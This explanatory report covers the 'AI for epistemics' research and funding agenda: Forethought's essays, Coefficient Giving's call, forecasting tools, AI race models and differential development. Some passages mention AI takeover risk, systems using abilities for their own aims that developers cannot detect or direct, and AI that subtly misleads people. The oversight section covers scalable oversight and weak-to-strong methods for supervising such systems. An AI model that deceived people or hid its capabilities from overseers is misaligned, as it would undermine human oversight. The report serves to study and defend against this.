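# AI for epistemics: the research and funding agenda for AI tools that improve human reasoning

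## What is "AI for epistemics", and who has promoted and funded it?

AI for epistemics is the effort to build AI systems that help people find out what is true, foresee the consequences of their choices and decide well. The word "epistemics" comes from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, and people in this field use it for how a person, institution or society forms its beliefs and how reliable those methods are. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an April 2026 article by the researchers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Lukas Finnveden, defines the field as getting AI systems to give answers that bring people closer to the truth, together with building tools that improve their users' reasoning. The field's main promoters have been Forethought, the research group that published the article; the funder Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025; and the Future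 of Life Foundation, which helps new projects and organisations get started.

For example, a voter might read a post claiming that burglaries in her city have doubled under the present mayor. She could paste it into an epistemic tool, which helps users find, check, weigh or forecast facts. A good tool would check the police figures, find that the city changed how it counts burglaries two years ago, and explain that this change accounts for most of the apparent rise. It would also give its level of confidence. A careful friend could do the same in an afternoon, so the tool mainly saves time, enough that she can check every post she doubts.

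A government official may have to decide whether to let a developer release a new AI system. She has test results from the developer, which has a stake in the decision, as well as a few outside evaluations and advisers who disagree with each other. She wants to know how likely the system is to help someone carry out a serious cyberattack in the next year, and how much a particular safeguard would reduce that probability. She cannot look up the answers in an existing record, and a mistake may be hard to undo.

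The field's promoters care most about helping officials. In its *Request for Proposals*, a call for projects on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, Coefficient Giving prioritized high-stakes decisions, especially those about global catastrophic risks, made by lawmakers, senior officials and executives at AI and biotechnology firms. It still expected most of the projects it funded to be general in scope, because it thought the principles of sound reasoning are much the same everywhere. However, a tool can do very well on a voter's question about burglary figures and still be unproven on the questions the funder cares about. The burglary question has a ground truth, meaning an independent answer against which anyone can check the tool's output, while an official's question will have one only later, and only in part, since she will never see what would have happened had she decided differently.

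### Capabilities and trust

In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Finnveden sorts projects into two groups. One group aims to improve AI systems' epistemic capabilities, meaning how well they forecast, analyse policy, weigh evidence and reason about strategy. He wants these abilities to grow faster than other AI abilities, such as writing software or inventing new technologies. He includes measuring them in this work, because a good benchmark (a standard set of test questions) gives developers a target and lets decision-makers see what the systems can do. Two projects he likes are experiments on which kinds of argument help people reach the truth on questions that are hard to check, and using AI to write and resolve forecasting questions in bulk, which would supply data that forecasting systems otherwise lack.

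The other group concerns what happens to an answer once a system has produced it. Finnveden describes its aim as "the diffusion and appropriate trust of AI-discovered information". He counts it as a failure when people ignore a system they should trust, and also when they believe one they should not. Suppose a forecasting system gives the official a 12% chance of a serious incident, and nobody could make a better estimate. The figure is no use to her if she cannot tell it apart from one that the developer's lobbyists got from their own system. She needs to know who trained the forecaster and how its earlier forecasts turned out. It would also help if experts from the opposition party had run their own checks and reached a similar view.

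Much of what Finnveden lists under trust is therefore about institutions and norms. Where AI systems do original research, he wants developers to be open about how the results were produced, and governments and companies to censor them as little as possible. He also wants many technically competent institutions with different political loyalties, so that nearly everyone can find one they trust to vouch for a method. Where AI systems talk with the public, he proposes independent evaluators who would publish the share of a system's statements that are clearly true, debatable or clearly false, and look for cases where it contradicts itself in front of different audiences. He also proposes a test that needs no access to the system's internals, in which evaluators let people talk with an AI system about a subject and then quiz them on related questions. If the conversations systematically make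 people's answers worse, the system may be misleading them, whether or not its individual statements are true. He is also open to legislation, such as a ban on paying a developer to make its AI more favourable to the payer. He is more worried about a law against AI falsehoods, since a government could use it to push a political agenda.

Most of the essay nevertheless deals with capabilities. Finnveden attributes this to how the essay came to be written and says he does not consider work on trust less important, though he found the technical projects somewhat more ready to start.

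The boundary between the two groups is loose, as he had already noted of an earlier version of the scheme. A forecaster's record measures its capability and is also the best reason for an outsider to believe it. Training a system to back each answer with a chain of justification that a reader can check step by step is a technical problem, but the purpose is trust. The 2026 definition's distinction between better answers and better tools does not match the one between capabilities and trust. The voter's fact-checker is a tool, and it can fail on capability, because its verdicts are wrong, or on trust, because the people who most need the verdicts don't believe them.

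By 2026 the emphasis had moved toward trust. In an April article for Forethought, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden write that the main obstacle two years earlier was the quality of the underlying AI models, but that by 2026 it was mostly a lack of development work. They are "pretty confident" that several very useful applications were already possible but had not been built. They expect the obstacles to change again as AI systems take over more of the research and programming. Anyone with enough computing power could then build strong tools quickly, and the hard part would be getting people to trust the right ones and keeping the tools accurate in areas where nobody can easily check them. The article contains no measurements, so these claims are the judgement of two people who have followed the field from its start.

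### From a standard of truthfulness to a programme

That start was "Truthful AI", an October 2021 paper by Owain Evans, Cotton-Barratt, Finnveden and five others. "Truthful AI" considered what it would take to hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness, and proposed that they should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. Negligent falsehoods are easier to judge than lies, because an evaluator does not have to establish what the system intended. The paper set out three tasks: settling on a clear standard, creating institutions that can judge whether systems meet it, and building systems that meet it reliably. In Finnveden's later terms, building such systems is capability work, and the standard and the institutions are work on trust. His worry about political misuse also appears in the paper,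 which warned that political interests might capture the evaluating bodies and use them for censorship or propaganda.

The 2021 paper was about what AI systems say. In Forethought's *Project ideas* (January 2024), Finnveden widened the subject to what people come to believe, and credited many of the ideas to the researcher Carl Shulman. He gave three reasons for hope. Developers might be able to make AI systems honest to a degree that few people are. AI would make thorough investigation much easier, so society could settle questions on which there is now little evidence. Experimenters can also control what an AI system has read, so they can test whether a method of reasoning gets the right answer to questions the system has never seen answered, which is very hard to do with human experts.

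He also worried that AI systems might become far better than people at persuasion, and that people might use AI assistants to shield themselves from any argument against what they already think. So the January list includes a group of projects on laws against harmful persuasion by AI, in addition to the two groups on developing the technology and getting people to use and appropriately trust it. Advocating such laws was one of his two favourite projects, and the other was founding an organisation that would use AI to investigate important questions. In the August essay, such laws are only one item among the norms for AI systems that talk with the public.

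In March 2025 Cotton-Barratt and Lizka Vaintrob published "AI Tools for Existential Security", also for Forethought. They proposed speeding up the AI applications that would help humanity avoid catastrophe, including epistemic tools, tools that help groups of people cooperate, and tools aimed at particular dangers. This is a form of differential development, the policy of speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-creating ones.

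In December 2025 the group began specifying products in a series called "design sketches". Forethought's profile page *Owen Cotton-Barratt* lists the dates of the 2026 pieces: a sketch of "angels on the shoulder" on 29 January, an overview on 5 February, tools for strategic awareness on 10 February, and technology for coordination on 5 April. Over about four years the work went from a standard for what AI systems assert to descriptions of software that someone could build.

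### Three organisations and a small circle

Forethought is a small research group that studies how to handle the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. It has supplied the field with arguments and vocabulary. Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician by training, is a research consultant there and previously worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

Open Philanthropy supplied most of the money recorded in this history. Its main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It came to AI for epistemics through forecasting, in which people put probabilities on future events and are scored afterwards. It had funded forecasting organisations for some years when *New Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024) announced in February 2024 that forecasting was now a focus area in its own right, with two full-time staff, Benjamin Tereick and Javier Prieto. Tereick described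 the goal as improving high-stakes decisions and said the team was still unsure which type of project was most promising. His announcement did not mention AI tools, which became central with the call for proposals in late 2025, for which the funder planned grants of about $8–10 million. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving that autumn. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), the new name reflected a wish to help more donors besides its founders find good projects, and the mission did not change.

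The Future of Life Foundation, which is separate from the Future of Life Institute, has worked as an incubator. Its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks of work on pilot projects in the San Francisco Bay Area, with possible help in founding an organisation afterwards. The foundation thought the programme "could be decisive in averting existential risk", but its announcement gave reasoning and no evidence for this. The foundation has since run a competition, announced in Sourbut and Jacobson's *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*, with about $200,000 in prizes for the best methods of using AI to build trustworthy knowledge bases on real disputed cases.

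Each organisation has its own name for the field. Coefficient Giving's call was for "AI for forecasting and sound reasoning", and the Future of Life Foundation prefers "AI for human reasoning", which includes tools for coordination. The organisations differ mostly in emphasis. Coefficient Giving was more confident about forecasting than about other tools and expected to fund more of it. The foundation asked its fellows to help people make sense of complex situations and act together.

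The same people turn up in all three places. Tereick and Prieto wrote Coefficient Giving's call with "substantial input from Lukas Finnveden", and thanked Cotton-Barratt for discussions and suggestions. They also thanked Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute and Deger Turan of the forecasting platform Metaculus. Open Philanthropy had funded both organisations. Oly Sourbut, whom Future of Life Institute's *How AI Can Help Humanity Reason Better* introduces as a researcher at the Future of Life Foundation, co-wrote Forethought's design sketches. Such overlap is normal in a young field, and it probably helped the ideas reach a funder quickly. But agreement among the three organisations is weak evidence that they are right, because much of it traces back to a few authors talking to each other.

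Coefficient Giving announced on 25 February 2026 that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, which became inactive on 30 March. It continues to make key forecasting grants through other funds, such as the one for transformative AI (AI able to automate almost all economically relevant work that people do). AI for epistemics was still an eligible subject in its open call for programmes and events, according to CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice of 19 March from a University of Washington research centre.

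### Chronology

The call for proposals appears to have opened in November 2025, probably before Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient Giving on the 18th, but the exact day is uncertain. Open Philanthropy (2025) did not mention the call in the newsletter of 6 November, and Coefficient Giving (2025) listed it among the past month's launches in the newsletter of 19 December. According to an early version of Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, applicants had to apply before 1 December to be included in the first round of reviews. The announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, still gave an email address under the old name.

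| Date | Event | People or organisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2021 | "Truthful AI", on standards of truthfulness for AI systems | Evans, Cotton-Barratt, Finnveden and others |
| 3 January 2024 | List of project ideas on epistemics | Finnveden, for Forethought |
| 19 February 2024 | Forecasting becomes an official focus area | Open Philanthropy |
| 23 August 2024 | Essay separating capabilities from trust | Finnveden, for Forethought |
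| March 2025 | "AI Tools for Existential Security" | Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, for Forethought |
| 14 July to 3 October 2025 | Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning | Future of Life Foundation |
| November 2025 (probable) | Call for proposals on forecasting and sound reasoning opens | Open Philanthropy |
| 18 November 2025 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving | Coefficient Giving |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | Design sketches of epistemic tools | Forethought, with Sourbut |
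| 7 February 2026 | Notice that the call has closed | Coefficient Giving |
| 25 February 2026 | Announcement that the Forecasting Fund is winding down (inactive from 30 March) | Coefficient Giving |
| 1 April 2026 | "AI for AI for Epistemics" | Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden, for Forethought |
| 5 April 2026 | Design sketch on coordination technology | Forethought, with Sourbut |
| 12 April 2026 | "AI impacts on epistemics: the good, the bad and the ugly" | Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar, for Forethought |

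## How are better reasoning tools supposed to reduce the risks of advanced AI?

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which a programme expects its work to produce the result it wants. For AI for epistemics the chain has six steps:

1. Someone builds an epistemic tool.
2. The tool is accurate on the questions that matter.
3. The people who make the important decisions use it.
4. Their beliefs move closer to the truth.
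5. Because of that, they make better decisions.
6. A catastrophe that would otherwise have happened does not happen.

The official deciding whether to approve a new AI system can use a forecaster to prevent a disaster only if several things are true. Someone must have built a forecaster that can handle a rare kind of cyberattack, and its estimate of 12% must be about right. She must consult it before she signs, believe it over the developer's own estimate of, say, 1%, and refuse the release or insist on a safeguard as a result. The system must also be one of the few that would have led to a disaster. Most releases would do no great harm whatever she decided, so even excellent advice usually prevents nothing, and the tool's value comes from a handful of decisions that nobody can identify in advance.

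### Unforced errors

The main argument that the chain could prevent a large share of the danger comes from Finnveden's August 2024 essay for Forethought. A catastrophe that nobody wants can happen because people misjudge the danger, or because they see it and run the risk anyway. Finnveden thinks misjudgement matters more. He writes that most of the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, comes from "unforced errors", or avoidable mistakes. Almost no powerful person wants AI to take over, he argues, but many of them underestimate how likely it is. If he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the danger (so that things they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten), his own probability of a takeover would "more than halve". He makes a similar argument about human extinction. The great majority of powerful people don't want it, and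 he strongly suspects that they could stop the few who do.

The halving is one person's judgement, and he shows no calculation behind it. It also measures how much safer he would feel on learning that people will be well calibrated, not how much safer the world would become if somebody improved their calibration. A world in which presidents and chief executives judge AI risk correctly probably differs from ours in other ways. Its institutions may be more competent, or a frightening accident may have made people take the risk seriously, and some of the extra safety would come from those differences. The benefit of better beliefs alone is therefore probably smaller than his figure suggests.

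Finnveden also claims that good reasoning tools would help with moral deliberation, or working out what is right. They could help people picture what a moral principle would lead to in practice, forecast which ways of deliberating will go wrong, and explain the factual causes of moral disagreement, so that people can decide which of their intuitions to trust. Most of this work is factual, and evaluators could test parts of it, but there is no ground truth for testing the final moral judgement. In his January 2024 list for Forethought, Finnveden hoped that methods that work on checkable questions would carry over to uncheckable ones. He also pointed out that someone who had reasoned badly about morality might well approve of the conclusions they reached.

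### Why early choices might last

Finnveden argues in the January list against waiting for more capable AI, even though it will presumably give better advice, because nobody knows whether AI will be able to analyse the problems before it can cause them. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that the value of speeding up a tool depends on whether doing so changes the order of events. If a dangerous capability arrives in March and the tool for assessing it in June, bringing the tool forward by four months makes it available in time. The same four months would make little difference if the tool were already a year early or two years late. Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob think the most commercially attractive tools may be sped up by only weeks or months, and neglected ones perhaps by years.

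Finnveden gives separate reasons for thinking that early choices could have lasting effects, which he calls path dependence. He considers these reasons less solid than his argument that the subject is important.

One of these reasons is that both good and poor reasoning can sustain themselves through feedback loops. People often accept the truth when they see it clearly enough, but someone whose methods are poor can't easily tell which methods would be better. In their April 2026 article for Forethought, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar add that the text AI systems write becomes training data for later systems, so errors may pass from one generation to the next. They say societies have recovered in the past because large-scale deception needs willing helpers and because people learn to recognise new tricks. Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar expect AI to weaken both safeguards by replacing the helpers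 and by changing things faster than people adapt. Their historical cases, such as the Enlightenment and cults that cut members off from their families, show that such loops exist. The cases don't show that loops involving AI would overwhelm the corrections, and the article has no measurements that bear on this.

Another reason is that people may agree to trust a method before they know its answers. Suppose that two parties in a parliament disagree about whether a tax will raise money. Each believes it is right and expects an honest forecasting system to confirm its view, so both might agree to be guided by the system. Once the system has answered, the losing party has a motive to call it unreliable. But the system needs a record of answers before anyone has good reason to trust it, and each answer on a disputed subject makes this kind of agreement harder to reach. The record could be built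 on questions about which nobody has strong feelings, though success on those is weaker evidence that the system is reliable on divisive ones.

Finnveden also thinks early investment matters. He can imagine leading AI companies working steadily on forecasting and strategic analysis and sharing the results with other institutions, but he can also imagine them putting nearly all their effort into technical research, though he admits this may only reflect his own ignorance. He worries that neglecting forecasting and strategic analysis would delay progress on them during the years when people first develop transformative AI. He doesn't think the neglect would be permanent, because sufficiently capable systems should be easy to apply to such questions later.

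Who gets access first could matter even if the technology developed at the same speed. If only one company or government has a much better forecaster, nobody else can check its claims about the forecaster's results. Finnveden would like AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful tools at about the same time.

### Three goals and two ways to pursue them

Finnveden derives three goals from these arguments. He wants society to adopt good norms for AI as a producer of knowledge, when it does original research, and for AI as a communicator, when it talks with people and answers their questions. He also wants AI systems to have high epistemic abilities relative to their other abilities, and people to have well-founded trust in those abilities.

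The openness and independent evaluation he proposes under the heading of trust serve the goals about norms. For AI as a producer of knowledge, he also suggests a government agency, non-partisan in practice, that would use AI to inform decisions or review how other agencies use it. His model is the Congressional Budget Office, which the United States Congress set up in the 1970s to reduce its reliance on the president's budget staff. He says his good impression of the office comes from its Wikipedia page and a survey of economists, in which more than 30 agreed that its forecasts had been credible and none disagreed.

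He breaks the goal about relative ability into three comparisons. He wants AI to be better at persuading people of true things than at persuading them of anything at all, better at understanding the world than at building new technologies, and better at serving its developers' aims than at pursuing aims of its own. In each case, the ability he wants is harder to measure. For example, a company can count how many people its system persuaded much more easily than how many it persuaded of something true. People disagree about whether anyone can raise epistemic abilities without raising the others, and the third goal depends on the answer.

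Finnveden distinguishes direct strategies, which work on these goals, from indirect ones, which produce demonstrations, tests and arguments showing that powerful epistemic AI is coming, so that others invest and prepare. A forecasting system that impresses a minister today may be obsolete in a year, but it will have succeeded if it prompts her to set up a team to evaluate its successors. The indirect route is easier because a demonstration gives its developer quick feedback, its methods needn't carry over to later systems, and it doesn't matter if a richer company eventually overtakes the developer.

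However, the indirect route has more steps, because the audience has to be impressed by a demonstration and then act on it. Finnveden isn't sure that a demonstration in one field would influence people much, since they may judge AI mainly by how clever it seems in general. Human forecasting has never become common in institutions, which might be a bad sign for AI forecasting. He thinks AI forecasting will be adopted more easily, because people already expect numerical scores from AI systems and the systems will eventually have large advantages over human experts. He is only "somewhat" in favour of the indirect route.

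### What the chain is worth in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and that it would fall by half if every important decision-maker had fully calibrated beliefs. Suppose also that the tools close a tenth of the gap between present beliefs and calibrated ones. The tools would then reduce the risk by 10% × 1/2 × 1/10, or half a percentage point, to 9.5%.

If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion or so people alive, cutting its probability by half a percentage point would save 40 million lives in expectation, so a funder might find even that small a reduction attractive. But if other people would have achieved four-fifths of the reduction without the funder's help, the funder's counterfactual impact, the difference its money made, is a tenth of a percentage point.

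| Illustrative case | Starting risk | Cut in risk from full calibration | Share of the gap closed | Fall in risk, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 10% | one half | one tenth | 0.5 |
| Few decision-makers use the tools | 10% | one half | one hundredth | 0.05 |
| People run most of the risk knowingly | 10% | one tenth | one tenth | 0.1 |
| Both of these problems at once | 10% | one tenth | one hundredth | 0.01 |
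| The starting risk is lower | 2% | one half | one tenth | 0.1 |

The calculation multiplies its terms, so the result depends most on the ones that could plausibly be close to zero. Building the tools is probably not one of these, if Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden are right that several useful ones were already possible in 2026. The share of the gap closed is much less certain, because it depends on how accurate a tool is, how many decision-makers use it and how many of those believe it. A share of one tenth could mean that the tool is accurate on half the relevant questions, two-fifths of decision-makers consult it, and half of those believe it. If only one in fifty consulted it, the share would drop to one two-hundredth, and even perfect accuracy would raise it only to one hundredth. The other uncertain term is how far better beliefs would reduce the risk, because that depends on what people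 do with them.

The calculation also assumes that partial improvement brings a proportionate benefit, which often isn't true of decisions. Suppose the official will block a release only if she thinks the chance of a disaster is above 10%, and the correct figure is 12%. If she now believes 2%, closing a tenth of the gap raises her estimate to 3%, and she still approves the release. If she now believes 9.9%, the same improvement raises it to just above 10%, so she blocks the release.

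Reducing risk this way is harder still when several people must all change their minds. If stopping a race requires convincing two rival governments, and the tools have a one in ten chance of convincing each, the chance of convincing both is only one in a hundred if the two chances are independent. A single tool that both governments trusted would link the chances and could raise the chance of convincing both towards one in ten. Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob hope for something like this when they write that AI systems with strong track records could "align expectations between parties". Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar leave open whether good outcomes depend on improving everyone's reasoning or only that of the clearest thinkers, although a tool for millions of voters and a tool for two heads of government would need very different designs.

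### When people see the danger and race anyway

More accurate beliefs may not lead to safer decisions. People who see a danger clearly may still press ahead, because stopping would leave them worse off than a rival who doesn't stop.

Past failures give the objection some support. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists cases such as institutions ignoring climate scientists for decades, the slow response to early warnings about COVID-19, and wars that all sides later regretted. But it notes that people sometimes misunderstand the facts and at other times understand the problem but fail to coordinate a response. Climate policy has involved both. On war, the profile cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that when leaders fight although a less damaging settlement exists, it is often because they can't share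 information or make reliable commitments.

In a passage in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They think similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Racing would probably also make governments and companies more secretive, which would deprive reasoning tools of the information they need.

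In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. Their general appetite for risk didn't significantly predict their later unsafe choices once the researchers accounted for who was ahead and what had already happened in the game. Unsafe development could persist even when it carried a substantial risk for the player who chose it. These findings come from exploratory analyses, and people playing a game may not behave as governments do. Still, they suggest that some tools could backfire, because a government that learns from an excellent intelligence tool that it has fallen behind may become less careful.

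A small model shows what accurate beliefs can and can't do. Two governments each choose to race or pause. If both pause, each gets 0. Winning is worth +100 and losing −100, though these values are again illustrative. If both race, they are equally likely to win. If only one races, there is some risk that everyone loses control of AI, and if both race, that risk is 1.5 times as high. Each government's choice depends on its estimate of the risk when only one races and on how much worse than defeat it considers a loss of control.

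| View of losing control | Races whatever the rival does | Races only if the rival races | Pauses whatever the rival does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten times as bad as defeat (−1,000) | below about 9% | about 9% to 17% | above about 17% |
| Three times as bad as defeat (−300) | below 25% | 25% to 40% | above 40% |

An epistemic tool can correct a government's estimate of the risk, which moves the government along its row. At 10%, a government in the upper row would pause if it knew that its rival would, and at 20% it would pause regardless. But a government that had feared 20% will start to race if it learns that the figure is 5%. Facts about the risk also don't determine which row a government is in, because that depends on what it values.

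Finnveden acknowledges this difficulty in a footnote to his 2024 essay, where he describes races whose participants think the gap between winning and losing is about as large as the gap between losing and an AI takeover. That matches the lower row above, where winning is worth +100, losing −100 and a takeover −300. He expects a state that understood the danger to stop races within its own borders, and is "decently optimistic" that countries would find a way to stop an international race if everyone involved put the probability of takeover at 20% or more. In the lower row, a 20% risk isn't enough to make either government pause alone. Yet both would be better off if they paused together, because a mutual race gives neither an advantage and exposes both to the risk. His optimism therefore depends on their ability to make a deal.

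### What coordination tools are for

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* pairs epistemic tools with coordination tools, which help people agree on a response to a danger and keep to it. Automated negotiation could search through many more possible agreements than human negotiators have time for. AI systems could also help verify treaties, for example as arms inspectors that don't leak what they see. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) likewise treats reasoning and coordination tools as one package.

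In a recorded conversation with her colleague Fin Moorhouse, Vaintrob gives an example of how confidential monitoring might work. A state has a large stock of computing power and wants to prove that it isn't using it in a way it has agreed not to, without revealing its actual uses. The other party to the agreement sends in an AI system that it trusts. The system examines everything, reports only whether the state has kept the agreement, and is then reset so that it can't pass on the rest. Each side would have to be sure that the inspector is honest and that the reset is real. Vaintrob says she has more to think through here, and she worries about whether governments would adopt such tools.

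These tools are very well suited to one kind of race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes four strategic situations, which depend on the balance between the size of a country's lead and the harm from losing control. In the one it calls "Trust", both states would rather pause together than race, but each fears pausing while the other keeps racing. Reliable monitoring addresses that fear. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that political will is not enough because a country could break its word, and that verification allows useful agreements even between countries that distrust each other.

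Better information about a rival can also help countries avoid an AI race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that no country is certain to race, and that a country that starts racing can convince its rival that both must race. Some races would then rest on a mistaken belief about the other side's intentions that epistemic tools could correct.

Other races would be harder to stop. In another of the four situations, the country that is behind sees a small chance to overtake a responsible leader and doesn't consider losing control bad enough to hold back, so it races. Monitoring would reveal this but wouldn't change its mind. The same holds for the left-hand column of the table above, where each government would race even if it were sure that its rival had paused. An agreement could work there only if inspectors caught cheating quickly and the other side could respond before the cheat had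 gained a useful lead. Inspections would also need to be backed by a credible penalty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accordingly calls for a halt that parties can enforce as well as verify, and warns that some developments in AI would rule out robust monitoring. Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob concede that coordination tools also create dangers, since small groups could use them to seize power and people could use commitment tools for extortion.

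Real diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. After their summit in late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, which will begin by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also plan a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Voice of America in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on what counts as serious. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks, but that the summit's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He said China is close enough behind the United States to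 believe it can catch up.

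## Can AI's epistemic abilities be advanced without advancing AI in general?

Epistemic tools need capable AI, which is also the source of the danger. A model that reasons better about how a cyberattack might unfold may also be better at carrying one out. If researchers could improve AI's reasoning only by improving AI in general, AI for epistemics would speed up the development of the systems it is supposed to prepare people for.

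The programmes' answer is differential development, which aims to get protective technologies in place before the dangers they guard against. General progress in AI tends to speed up both. For example, it would bring forward software that blocks dangerous orders for synthetic DNA, but also AI that can help an amateur design a virus.

Finnveden favours epistemic abilities for a similar reason. In his 2024 essay for Forethought, he writes that he fears new technologies could lead to accidents, mainly AI takeover, and misuse, mainly bioweapons. He thinks better understanding could reduce both dangers, so he suspects, though he isn't confident, that it would be good if AI's ability to understand the world improved relative to its ability to build things.

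Slowing the dangerous technologies could produce the same ordering. In Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob say some of this should happen, but they consider it less promising and less neglected than speeding up helpful applications. Trying to delay a technology antagonizes the people working on it, while nearly everyone welcomes a useful tool. Delay also needs wide agreement, because when one investor refuses to back a risky product, another can usually step in. Anyone can build a helpful tool without permission, but this freedom also makes mistakes hard to undo, since inventors who publish a forecasting method can't withdraw it if it turns out to improve weapons design.

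### Three contrasts

Finnveden's three comparisons between abilities he wants and abilities he wants less of need more exact definitions before anyone can test them.

The comparison he calls "asymmetric persuasion" sets how capable AI is of persuading people of true things against how capable it is of persuading people of anything. Suppose that one system convinces 70% of its listeners when its claim is true and 60% when it is false, while another convinces 70% and 20%. Both are equally good at spreading the truth, but the second is much safer, because listeners who follow it will rarely end up believing something false. A developer who simply trains a system to win arguments will probably raise both percentages. (Finnveden cited one early test in which models were much better at persuading people of true things.)

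He compares how useful AI is for understanding and predicting the world with how useful it is for creating new technologies. He counts forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy as understanding, and programming, research on AI and biology, and making robots as building.

The remaining comparison, which he calls "aligned capabilities", is between the knowledge and understanding that developers can use for their own goals and what AI systems can use for theirs. If the systems can use more, a takeover becomes more likely, because they would have powers that people lack and might not even know about. Even without a takeover, he sees a problem if developers can use a system's full ability only for goals that are easy to measure. They could then get it to produce a powerful technology, but not to forecast correctly whether releasing that technology would cause an irreversible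 catastrophe.

An ability can rate well on one of these comparisons and badly on another. Strategic analysis counts as understanding, so Finnveden wants more of it. But if a system becomes an excellent strategist and its developers can't direct or even detect that skill, the balance of control has worsened.

### Why understanding might differ from building

Comparing understanding with building is useful only if someone can improve one faster than the other. Finnveden gives four reasons to think this is possible and admits that each has exceptions. Forecasting and AI research are good test cases because he treats them as central examples of understanding and building, respectively.

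One reason is that AI researchers usually get better feedback than forecasters. An AI researcher can train a small model overnight and see in the morning whether its test score has risen. An official who is given a 12% chance of a serious cyberattack next year must wait a year to learn whether one happened, and even then will have very little evidence about whether 12% was the right figure. Questions about tomorrow's news can be checked tomorrow, though, and Finnveden expects AI systems to write, answer and mark such questions in bulk. He thinks there will be too little data to train this way on questions one to twelve months ahead, and none beyond a year. AI research's advantage in feedback therefore applies to long-range forecasting but hardly at all to short-range forecasting, which is the easiest kind to train. Some questions in AI research are also slow to answer, such as whether a safety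 method that works on today's models will still work on much larger ones.

Another reason is that builders can more often use exact mathematical models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) describes the well-known finding that a language model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data and computing power. A company can therefore estimate the result of a very large training run from small ones. No such curve gives the chance that two governments will reach an agreement. Coefficient Giving's call concentrated on questions like this, which forecasters can't settle with a statistical model alone. This reason holds up well, although the funder also wanted tools that build quantitative models of such questions, and those tools would narrow the difference.

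Finnveden also thinks that technology is more specialised, while understanding depends on combining messy information from many fields. An engineer can improve the way a model learns without knowing any politics, whereas someone forecasting cyberattacks has to consider software flaws, criminal gangs, insurance and law. But AI companies also want general assistants that can handle messy information. Coefficient Giving expects these companies to add search and reasoning features and to build systems that learn unfamiliar tasks on the job. This seems the weakest of Finnveden's reasons, because better handling of messy information would help almost any use of AI.

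His last reason is politics. People who want to understand a tax or a treaty have to correct for their own loyalties, and so does an AI system trained on their writing, whereas programmers seldom have this problem. The reason is stronger for policy analysis than for forecasting, because scoring forecasters on results already penalises partisan guesses. Work on this problem is also the least likely to advance AI in general, since removing a political slant from a model's judgement of tax policy should not make it better at designing chips. Financial interests can cause a similar bias in AI research, as when a developer estimates the danger of its own product.

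### Methods for questions without an answer key

If weak feedback is the main obstacle to better understanding, methods that make up for it should help understanding most. Finnveden names three related lines of research, all of which began as work on making AI safe.

Scalable oversight means helping people to supervise AI systems whose work they couldn't judge alone, usually by giving them AI assistance. Suppose the official's forecaster supports its 12% with an argument of twenty steps, each simple enough for her to check. She has time to check only five, so she picks them at random. If one step is false, she has a one in four chance of finding it. A developer who penalises the system heavily whenever a checker finds an error can push it towards arguments without false steps, even though no one checks a whole argument. The results so far are modest. In studies that Canale reviews, researchers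 had AI systems debate in front of a weaker AI judge, and stronger debaters made the judge only slightly more accurate. Oversight also succeeded less often as the gap in ability between system and overseer grew.

In weak-to-strong generalisation, an idea from OpenAI, researchers train a large model on a smaller, less capable model's answers to a set of questions, including the wrong answers. The large model could simply learn to repeat the mistakes. The researchers hope it will instead learn the intended task and answer correctly where the small model went wrong, because its earlier training already gave it the relevant knowledge. The small model stands in for people supervising a system more capable than they are. According to Canale, weak teachers have brought out only part of what a strong model can do. In forecasting, a developer might train a system on policy analysts' judgements and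 hope that it surpasses them. But the system might learn to predict what the analysts would say, including their errors, and without ground truth it would be hard to tell which had happened.

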